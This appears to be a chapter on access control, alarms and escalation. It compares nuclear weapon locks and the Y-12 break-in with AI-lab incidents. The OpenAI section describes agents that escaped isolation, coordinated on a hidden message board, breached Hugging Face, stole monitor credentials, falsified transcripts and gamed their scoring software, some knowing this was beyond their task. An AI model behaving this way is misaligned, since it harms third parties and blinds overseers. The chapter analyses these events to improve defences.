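Revocation is probably the easiest step to neglect. Engineers complain quickly when they lack a permission they need, but they have no reason to mention one left over from a finished project and may not even know they have it. Permissions therefore pile up unless they have an expiry date, which ends access even if everyone forgets about it.

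### Guards and coded locks

In the first years of the nuclear age, the United States controlled its weapons mainly through guards and custody rules. An American team that inspected allied airfields in Germany and Turkey found aircraft ready to take off with usable nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and the only visible sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine.

A **permissive action link** is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. The order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four possible aims in order of difficulty. The locks could stop a lone psychotic, meet the legal and political requirements of US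 control, prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis, or make a weapon useless to whoever seized it. Wiesner thought existing measures met at least part of the first aim. The last would require a weapon that destroyed itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock. He estimated that the whole programme would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

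Unlike a sentry, a lock does not get tired or defer to an allied officer, and it still works if the guards are dead or are themselves the threat. But it cannot keep people away from the weapon, call for help, or stop a thief from carrying the weapon off, as guards can. A lock also gives guards time to recover a stolen weapon before anyone can use it. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) accordingly treats weapon design as one part of control, alongside operating procedures, security and safety rules.

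Wiesner also saw how people could cancel the lock's advantages. Any level of command could hold the combination, and if commanders gave it to the American custodian in the field, he wrote, control would revert to what it had been before the locks. The lock would still be in place, but the safeguard would again be the custodian's discipline.

### Did Minuteman crews have a code of zeros?

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles in silos in the United States. According to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials in August 1963 were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to lock them too. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, later recalled personally making sure that the missiles had locks.

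Bruce Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, told McNamara that the locks were there but everyone knew the combination. McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged". According to Blair's *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, had quietly set the locks to all zeros because it feared they would interfere with a wartime launch. Crews following the launch checklist had to confirm that nobody had dialled in any other digit.

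Press reports in 2013 revived the story that Minuteman missiles had been enabled by a code of eight zeros, and a congressional committee asked whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military flatly denied ever using such a code.

Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own documents. A technical manual in force from June 1973 lists eight zeros as the normal setting of the code switches in the launch centre. Its launch checklist includes a step for turning the switch that unlocks the missiles, but none for entering a code first. The March 1978 manual adds that step. Blair also quotes Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes "removing the launch enable code" from the launch centres. From then on, crews would receive the code with the order to fire.

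These documents strongly support the part of Blair's claim that matters most for safety, which is that before 1977 a crew had everything it needed to unlock its missiles without a code from outside. The evidence for the zeros is slightly weaker. The manual gives them as the setting for normal conditions, and the claim that the crew would have left them there during a launch rests on the missing step and on Blair's own experience. The Air Force may not have regarded a row of zeros as a code, in which case its denial could be literally true but misleading. The documents reach the public through one party to the dispute, but he gives page and paragraph numbers that others can check.

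The all-zero code removed the obstacle to a launch by a crew that agreed to act without orders, which is the case where the two-person rule is least effective. One person still could not launch a missile, because two officers had to turn their keys.

Blair's 2004 essay describes his own campaign to have the locks activated as a protection against terrorists, but the official history he later quoted gives a staffing reason for the 1977 change. Strategic Air Command wanted to let one officer sleep while the other stayed on watch, and it needed something to prevent an unauthorised launch in the meantime. Blair adds that the command hoped to save money with a smaller crew force, and that officers had already been sleeping on duty in breach of the two-person rule. The command had seen the locks as a threat to its mission, but it accepted them once they solved a staffing problem.

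A working code also takes effort to maintain that a code of zeros doesn't. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that crews change the Minuteman codes every year, which means opening each launch site for up to 20 hours and posting extra guards.

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. Its managers planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. In the early hours of 28 July that year, three activists cut through three fences, reached the building that holds the highly enriched uranium, and defaced its outer wall. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found failures at several levels, including neglected equipment, poor responses to alarms and weak oversight.

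Several alarms went off, and the guards knew immediately, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. A guard inside the building searched the area with a movable camera, although policy required a fixed one because intruders can watch a moving camera and stay out of its view. The camera showed the intruders, but the guard missed them. Another guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. When the activists beat on the wall with a hammer, guards assumed they were maintenance workers, who, the guards said, often turned up at night without warning. The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle to answer a phone call. He noticed the intruders only when they walked up to him to surrender.

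A fixed camera that should have covered the spot had not worked for about six months. Another device would probably have exposed the intruders as soon as they entered the fenced zone, but one of its features was broken and nobody knew for how long. Staff tested such devices by checking that they sent a signal, not that every function worked.

The repairs were slow partly because Y-12 classed its cameras as "security significant" rather than "critical". The Energy Department required staff to start repairing critical security equipment within 24 hours, and Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas, put its cameras in that category. Even for critical items, a senior contractor official at Y-12 gave a repair time of five to ten days, and later admitted that this was a goal, not a requirement. Maintenance workers also had to install a new $85 million security system with no extra staff, which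 delayed repairs to the old equipment.

Managers tolerated the backlog because, where a camera was broken, they could send an officer to look whenever an alarm sounded. One federal official told the investigators that cost considerations could make such "compensatory measures" permanent. Each broken camera therefore left Y-12 relying on a procedure instead of an engineered safeguard, although nobody had decided that the site should depend more on its guards.

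Meanwhile, after federal officials told the site to plan for a smaller budget, the guard contractor stopped nightly interior patrols, reduced roving patrols and announced plans to cut 70 jobs. Officials received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody assessed the combined effect of the outages. One company managed the equipment and another managed the guards, who often learned that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it.

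False alarms probably made matters worse, because people who respond to many of them start to expect the next alarm to be false too. A senior official thought that the combination of false alarms and heavy use of compensatory measures may have made the guards complacent. The inspector general does not say how many false alarms there were, so it is unclear how much they contributed, but Y-12 took steps to reduce them after the break-in.

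Federal overseers rated the site highly, based on quarterly reports that relied on the contractors' assessments of themselves. Some officials believed that if a contractor had identified a fault and put a compensatory measure in place, they could not make it repair the fault. A review in May 2012 had found a high probability of detecting intruders, which was true of the alarms, but the review covered only the alarms.

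Tests of the guards were not much more reliable. In 2004 the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General found that two guards had seen the simulations for a performance test in advance, and it heard of similar cheating going back to the mid-1980s. The office later reported that, after the break-in, an inspector came across the next day's test for guards in the vehicle of the guard official escorting him.

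The break-in shows that expensive security equipment can deteriorate unnoticed until security depends on people. It does not show that thieves could have taken uranium, because the activists never got inside the building. In *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, quotes a later audit that found Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrades and still had no comprehensive way to manage its security and access control systems together. POGO also objected, in *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, that the only person to lose his job was a guard who had apprehended the activists. Dismissing him could not repair the cameras, whatever he had done wrong.

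### An unauthorised change at xAI

Access controls also have to protect the instructions that govern an AI system. A **system prompt** is text that a company places ahead of users' messages to tell a model how to behave. Anyone who can edit it can change the answers that every user receives.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said in a statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and the person who made it had bypassed the company's code review. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said it had reversed the change.

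xAI then published Grok's prompts so that the public could examine every change. It also promised extra checks to ensure that employees could not alter the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

Of these remedies, only the extra checks could prevent another such change. The monitoring team acts after a change has been made, and a public prompt lets outsiders spot one only afterwards, and only if the published text is the text Grok is using. The checks would be an engineered barrier if the system running Grok rejected any prompt that lacked a second person's approval, but xAI did not explain how they would work. A review rule that the system did not enforce would still depend on employees following it, as before.

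VentureBeat pointed out that xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how the change got through. The account comes entirely from the company, and a lone employee's misconduct is a convenient explanation for an embarrassing answer. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. If both explanations are true, an employee could still get around the review three months after xAI learned that this was possible.

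### Model weights and outbound traffic at Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. It judged that its newest models had become a target for well-resourced attackers, and that its use of software agents had outgrown its existing approach to access and monitoring. As part of this effort, it cut the number of people and programs with **standing access** to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that stays in force rather than expiring after one task.

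The number of accounts matters because an attacker needs only one. Suppose each account has a one in 2,000 chance of being taken over in a year, independently of the others. With 1,000 accounts, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. With 50 accounts, it is about 2.5%. Real accounts are not independent, since one stolen list of passwords can expose many of them, but having fewer accounts still gives an attacker fewer ways in. Anthropic has not said how many accounts it had before or after the cut, so outsiders cannot judge how much the risk fell.

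Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Someone who reaches the weights still has to find a way to get them out, and a model that tries to contact other people's computers also has to get past the block. If staff forget to add a rule, the route stays closed and the engineer who needs it soon asks for it, whereas on an open network the route would stay open and nobody would complain. Staff still have to refuse requests for unnecessary exceptions and close exceptions they no longer need.

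Other measures guard against accidental errors and changes like the one at xAI. Anthropic's internal services must verify one another's identity before they communicate, and software reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It asks outside testers to keep the keys that connect to a model outside the test environment. Strategic Air Command took a similar step when it removed the Minuteman code from the launch centre.

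None of this prevented the attacks by Claude models that became known in July, because the attacks started from the contractor's machines, where Anthropic's default block did not apply.

### Outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview

Contractors had already caused an access problem in April. On the 7th, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, offering it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg based its report on one unnamed source and documents, supported by screenshots and a live demonstration.

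Anthropic at first said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, later relayed Anthropic's statement that it had revoked the access, in effect confirming that it had occurred. The details still come from Bloomberg's report.

According to Fortune (2026), which summarises that report, one member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed where to find the model using details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained by stealing data from Mercor, an AI training company. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic told reporters that it had no evidence of any effect beyond the vendor's environment.

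The group could use the model but, as far as anyone has reported, did not copy its weights, so Anthropic could cut off the access. The case still shows that a list of approved organisations guarantees little, because Anthropic could choose its partners carefully but each partner or vendor decided which of its staff and contractors to let in. A hard-to-guess location gave little protection against somebody who already had a contractor's access and knew the company's habits.

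### Why staff accept broad access

Broad access makes work faster. When a training run fails at night, the on-call engineer may need its logs, its settings and a saved copy of the model, and cannot know which will reveal the fault. Researchers often have their best ideas while looking at something nobody assigned to them. Requiring them to justify each request in advance favours work whose results they can already predict.

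The time lost to narrower access is easy to estimate. If 400 researchers each need an extra permission twice a week and wait half an hour for it, the company loses 400 hours of work a week, or about ten full-time employees. The benefit is a theft that does not happen, which nobody can observe. The delays also fall mostly on the researchers, while a theft would harm the whole company and perhaps many people outside it. Individual researchers therefore have good reasons to want more access than the company should give them.

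Introducing the controls also disrupts other work. During its security drive, Anthropic paused most new product features and moved some researchers off model training. It did not let teams return to their previous work until they had met strict criteria, which most had done by early summer. A company that is falling behind a rival would find such a pause much harder to accept.

Controls that are too tight can also fail because staff work around them. Staff who wait too long for permission may use a colleague's login, so the log records the wrong person, or keep a private copy of a file where no control applies. Strategic Air Command's all-zero codes were the same kind of workaround, used across a whole missile force.

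Strategic Air Command feared that a lock might stop the country from answering a nuclear attack, whereas an AI researcher who cannot open a file usually loses only an afternoon. The nearest equivalent in AI is an emergency in which the engineer on call lacks permission to shut down a dangerous run. A company can avoid this by separating permissions, so that many people can stop a run but very few can copy the weights. It can also let engineers give themselves extra access immediately in an emergency, if the system alerts someone else and the access expires within hours.

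Much of the broad access at a typical company probably serves no purpose. The company can check by comparing the accounts that can read the weights with the accounts that logs show did so in the past three months. If 1,000 accounts have access and only 60 used it, the company could remove access for the other 940 and slow down almost nobody.

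## Alarms, monitoring and escalation

An alarm prevents nothing until somebody acts on it, and at the Y-12 uranium plant nobody promptly did.

A warning normally passes through five steps before it prevents harm. A signal appears, someone sees it, they judge what it means, they pass it to people with more authority or expertise (**escalation**), and a person with authority stops the work.

A second checker gives an organisation another chance to catch an error, but every extra step in this chain adds delay and a point where the warning can be lost. If each of the five steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

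Organisations can reduce the number of steps between a warning and a response. A sailor with the authority to stop all flying on an aircraft carrier doesn't have to pass the warning on or wait for permission. An automatic shutdown, like the one at Three Mile Island, needs no human judgement. But these shortcuts are practical only if false alarms are rare or stopping causes little disruption or expense.

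### Why rare events make alarms hard to trust

False alarms easily outnumber real ones when the danger is rare. Six of the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's July review were harmful. A detector that caught all six and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would raise about 1,410 false alarms, so only one alert in 236 would be real.

More generally, let h be the share of runs that are harmful, s the share of harmful runs that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. Then:

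share of alerts that are real = hs / (hs + (1 − h)f)

In the example, the detection rate s is already 100%, so only a lower false-alarm rate f can raise the share of alerts that are real. If f falls to 0.1%, about one alert in 25 is real. For half the alerts to be real, f would have to be about one in 23,500.

At ten minutes per alert, checking all 1,416 alerts to find the six harmful runs takes 236 hours, or about six working weeks. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.6% of the time. Reviewers may therefore grow complacent, as the guards at Y-12 did, and they get little practice with real alarms.

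Making a detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more real cases through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports this trade-off in a detector that screens the actions of Claude Code, a tool that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecked the flagged actions, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test it on, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

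If a detector with those error rates screened the 141,006 runs, the first stage alone would raise about 12,000 false alarms. The two stages together would raise 564, but on average they would miss one of the six harmful runs.

### How people respond to frequent alerts

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, overdoses and dangerous drug combinations. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between about half and nearly all of these alerts, depending on the study. Many of the overrides were justified, so a high override rate does not prove that doctors are careless.

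The same ambiguity applies to Claude Code, which can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, compared with 93% in the company's earlier account. Most of the commands are probably safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they do sometimes read what they are asked to approve.

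Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's detector blocked 89% of the same commands.

The results also suggest that people would add little as a second check on the detector. Human review is most needed when the detector misses a dangerous command, but testers refused only six of the 116 it missed (5%), compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked.

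Anthropic used this study to justify making the detector the default, and the testers had none of their own code at risk. Swain and Guttmann estimated that people check far more carefully when their own safety depends on it, so engineers guarding a live system might do better. The study may also overstate the decline during a session, if the testers who got through 50 requests were quicker to click from the start. But some users have stopped checking altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the permission requests switched off.

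### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI staff had seen several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran many AI agents on machines that it meant to isolate from the internet and from one another. The agents got out by exploiting flaws in a shared service that supplied the machines with software, which they also used as a message board.

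According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs had started leaving messages on a message board by 12 May. They reached the internet on 26 May, and an internal team noticed both the message board and the disallowed access around that time.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents had a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

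Late on 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Responders found the next day that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and reported a flaw to its maker. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

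Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving credentials for the shared service. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and created an administrator account. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that its own agents were probably the attackers.

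| Warning | How far it got | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw the message board and the internet access | Leaders of the July response did not know about it |
| 27 June | Responders investigated and found the message board | Staff judged that the run could continue |
| 5 July | Leaders managed a formal security incident | OpenAI repaired the service and restarted without understanding what the agents had been doing |
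| 19 July | Responders stopped the runs | Stopping began more than five hours after the alert, and six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended |

OpenAI published two accounts on the same day in August. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they should have. The second wording is fairer for 27 June, because by then staff had already traced the activity to a particular test.

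### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI had a better way to detect what the agents were planning but was not using it on these evaluations. Its models write out their reasoning as they work, in a **chain of thought**, and the company uses other models to search it for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get round safeguards. Before the incident, OpenAI ran such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal use of coding agents. It explains in the technical report that monitoring had historically focused on coding rather than research.

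OpenAI had also deliberately reduced other safeguards because it wanted to measure how well the models could hack, and a filter that blocked hacking would have prevented that. This is a good reason to switch off filters, but not to switch off a monitor that only reads the text and alerts staff. Such a monitor changes the result of a test only if somebody decides to stop the test.

Anthropic's models also ran without the company's usual monitoring in its three incidents, so the gap was not unique to OpenAI. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told journalists that running models with hacking safeguards off was "potentially a factor" in recent incidents, though he did not point to a specific case.

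OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged its security team before the agents breached Hugging Face. In October it published the results of a replay of the recorded activity. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors in the replay raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach.

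This estimate may be a best case. OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the replay tested them on a case they were partly built to catch. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) notes that nobody has published an independent validation. It is also unclear which moment OpenAI counts as the escape, because its timeline shows agents back on the internet more than three days before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face.

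The estimate also covers only the first steps of the chain. An earlier page would have given staff more time to stop the agents, but the alert on 27 June already gave them two weeks. The monitors might have provided a clearer message. A responder alerted to network scanning has to guess its purpose, but may be able to read it in a chain of thought.

### What the independent investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

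They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the test's answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers themselves. But they wrongly believed that the software would also check whether they had solved the tasks in the intended way.

Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, which is a problem for any monitor that relies on those records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. However, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made about 7% of the transcripts inaccurate in places, for example by making it look like they had run a different command. All the cases they saw were small and easy to notice, but a more careful forgery could mislead a monitor.

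The investigation cannot establish what went wrong among OpenAI's staff. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report, the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. Nobody outside the company has therefore confirmed its account of who knew what in May, June and July, or its estimate of when the monitors would have paged staff.

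The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. They say that, except where they note otherwise, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they considered how their report might affect companies' willingness to invite outsiders again. Because the transcripts were so long, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". Reviewers of AI agents' records thus face much the same problem as staff who answer alarms, since there is too much material for people to read and the software that reads it for them makes mistakes.

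### Secrecy, poor security or misaligned models?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. She used the term **structural secrecy** for the way division of labour and hierarchy keep safety information from those who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. Each group knows its own part of the work, and a warning can lose its meaning when it reaches people who don't know the background.

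The 5 July response fits this description well. One team had seen the internet access in late May, and responders had found the message board on 27 June, yet the leaders in charge on 5 July did not know about the board. They treated the problem as a security break-in, so closing the known route and restarting would have seemed reasonable. OpenAI says that agents' behaviour may not fit existing categories of safety or security incident, and that several specialist teams may be needed to recognise it. The security advisory firm IANS came to a similar view in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

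Structural secrecy is a weaker explanation for 27 June. The responders that day knew that agents were scanning the network and sending one another messages, and they still let the run continue. In Reason's terms this looks like a mistake, because OpenAI has not suggested that anyone broke a rule. OpenAI has not made clear whether the team that saw the internet access in May reported it, so outsiders can't tell whether that warning was lost on its way up or never sent.

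Other critics blame OpenAI's security and object to the attention given to "rogue" models. The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container. He said people would demand stronger safeguards rather than marvel at the chemical. On this view, the escalation failures were secondary because proper isolation would have prevented the incident.

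OpenAI replies that it had tested the isolation and that the agents used previously unknown flaws. This is a fair defence of the original design but a poor one of the restart on 7 July, because by then OpenAI knew that agents could take over the shared service. It reconnected them to a rebuilt version, which contained them for about a day.

OpenAI also concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but did it anyway, while others refused to take part. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems, which training had sometimes rewarded, became more common as the run went on.

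The test itself encouraged this behaviour. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report does not include the prompt the company gave the agents in July. Without it, outsiders cannot judge how plainly the agents disobeyed.

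*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the report, argues that reasonable monitoring would have caught the behaviour. It also warns that treating the symptoms is not the same as reducing misalignment. The result with ChatGPT's instructions illustrates the difference, because the instructions change a model's behaviour without changing the model. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, takes the models' conduct even more seriously and calls the incident a major warning shot.

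The three explanations are compatible because they account for different parts of the incident. Misalignment explains why the agents tried to break out, and weak isolation explains why they succeeded. The failures of judgement and communication, more than either of these, explain why agents were still breaking out nearly eight weeks after staff first noticed. They were also the easiest to correct at the time. On 27 June, OpenAI could have prevented the attack without a better model or a flawless barrier by stopping the run and keeping it stopped until the company understood what the agents were doing.

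### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack. The new rules contain two separate 30-minute periods. The first is the goal for how soon the monitoring system should notify staff after concerning activity comes to light.

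The second applies to the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary. These alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A severe case could therefore continue for about an hour if both periods were used in full, compared with the five and a half hours between alert and action on 19 July.

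CyberScoop reported that unresolved problems would pause the work automatically, but OpenAI says only that it expects staff to pause it. The rule is therefore a procedural safeguard. OpenAI is developing software to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and ultimately wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically.

The most important change is a new rule that responders to a severe alert need evidence to let the work continue, so doubt leads to a pause. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI also says it will specify which behaviours staff must escalate (including unauthorised coordination between agents), which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. A clear rule on restarts might have prevented the resumption on 7 July if it had required the approver to consult the team that saw the internet access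 in May.

However, the 30-minute limit helps only if the monitoring system or a person classes the alert as severe. The 27 June alert might not have qualified. Agents had gained administrator control of the shared service the day before, but responders did not discover this until 5 July. At the time, they saw network scanning during a hacking test, which is easy to mistake for normal activity.

False alarms will also make the rule harder to keep. Each one that staff cannot resolve in time now interrupts somebody's research, which gives staff a reason to call doubtful alerts false. To reduce false alarms, OpenAI sends alerts through several layers of software before paging anyone. As Diario TI describes the system, simple detectors set to allow many false alarms pass suspicious activity to a model that reads the agent's recent work. Other AI agents then investigate what remains. Each layer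 can also discard real cases. If three layers each kept 95% of the real cases they received, only about 86% would get through all three.

The number of cases awaiting review may already be very large. In September 2026 Mother Jones, citing an Axios report based on unnamed sources, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. Most came from internal safety tests, which companies may design to provoke such behaviour, and the sources knew of no tangible harm, so the figure is a poor guide to how dangerous the models are. But if there were 20,000 incidents and each took half an hour to review, the reviews would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work.

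### What would show that the rules work

The best evidence so far comes from a real incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. This is stronger evidence than the replay because OpenAI did not know in advance what the model would do. But it is one case, it happened when the company was unusually alert, and the times do not include how long staff took to stop the run.

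OpenAI could test the whole chain from alarm to pause by planting realistic signs of an escape in its monitoring system and measuring how long staff take to pause the work. Staff should not know when a drill is coming, unlike the Y-12 guards who saw a test in advance. Some drills should imitate behaviour that differs from the Hugging Face attack. By the 3/n rule, 60 independent drills without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the chain fails in no more than about 5% of such cases.

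Drills don't reveal what the monitors miss in ordinary work. To find those misses, OpenAI already sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that its first detectors did not flag. If the next layer found three real cases in this sample, about 60 had probably got past the first detectors. The estimate would still leave out cases that the next layer also missed, so people should examine part of the sample too.

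Someone other than the original responder should also review a sample of the alerts that staff dismissed as false. METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). For the escalation rules, a useful log would include how many severe alerts staff received, how many they dismissed, and how many led to a pause. It should contain some pauses that turned out to be unnecessary, because if it contained none, staff would probably be dismissing doubtful alerts, as they did on 27 June.

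## Gradual departure from the rules under pressure

A team that dismisses one doubtful alert and suffers no harm will find the next one easier to dismiss. Over months or years, small departures like this can change how an organisation works, even though nobody decides to lower its standards. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed a general model of this process. The best-documented example of the process is the series of decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

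### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes everyday work as movement within three boundaries. An organisation that crosses the economic boundary goes out of business. Staff who cross the workload boundary have more to do than they will accept. Work that crosses the safety boundary can end in an accident.

Written rules always leave people some choice about how and when to do a job, so they try different ways of doing it. Rasmussen compares these small variations to the random movement of gas molecules, but two steady pressures push practice towards the safety boundary. Managers reward lower costs, which moves practice away from the economic boundary, and staff look for easier ways to work, which moves it away from the workload boundary.

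People notice the economic and workload boundaries long before they reach them, because they see the accounts and feel tired. The safety boundary is much harder to see because hazardous operations usually have several defences, so skipping one has no visible effect.

Suppose that staff make a dangerous error once in 100 operations, and that three independent checks each miss one error in 100. An accident then happens once in 100 million operations. If two of the checks lapse, an accident happens once in 10,000 operations, so the risk is 10,000 times higher. But an organisation that performs 1,000 operations a year would still expect only one accident in a decade, so the staff who dropped the checks have probably noticed only the time they saved.

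Where the safety boundary lies also depends on what other people are doing. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, trucks carried excess loads, the ferry took too many passengers, and managers pressed the crew to hurry. Each department could see what it gained but not how close the others had already brought the ship to capsizing.

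Rasmussen concludes that if investigators remove the cause of one accident, another cause will probably trigger a similar accident later, and that if engineers widen the safety margin, people will tend to use up the extra room. Safety campaigns push practice back from the limits of safe operation, but only while the campaigns last. He prefers to show staff where those limits are and let them practise working near them.

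His evidence is mostly court reports on disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. These support his claim that competitive pressure came before the accidents, but don't show how fast practice departs from the rules or how many companies under the same pressure stayed well within safe limits. The model describes a plausible mechanism but cannot predict when a particular organisation will have an accident.

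### Local practice over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were there to keep Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone. According to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, the pilots were under the control of an Air Force radar plane and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones. Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* quotes the Air Force secretary, who had said the year before that missions supporting UN peacekeeping needed no special training because "pre-mission briefings are sufficient".

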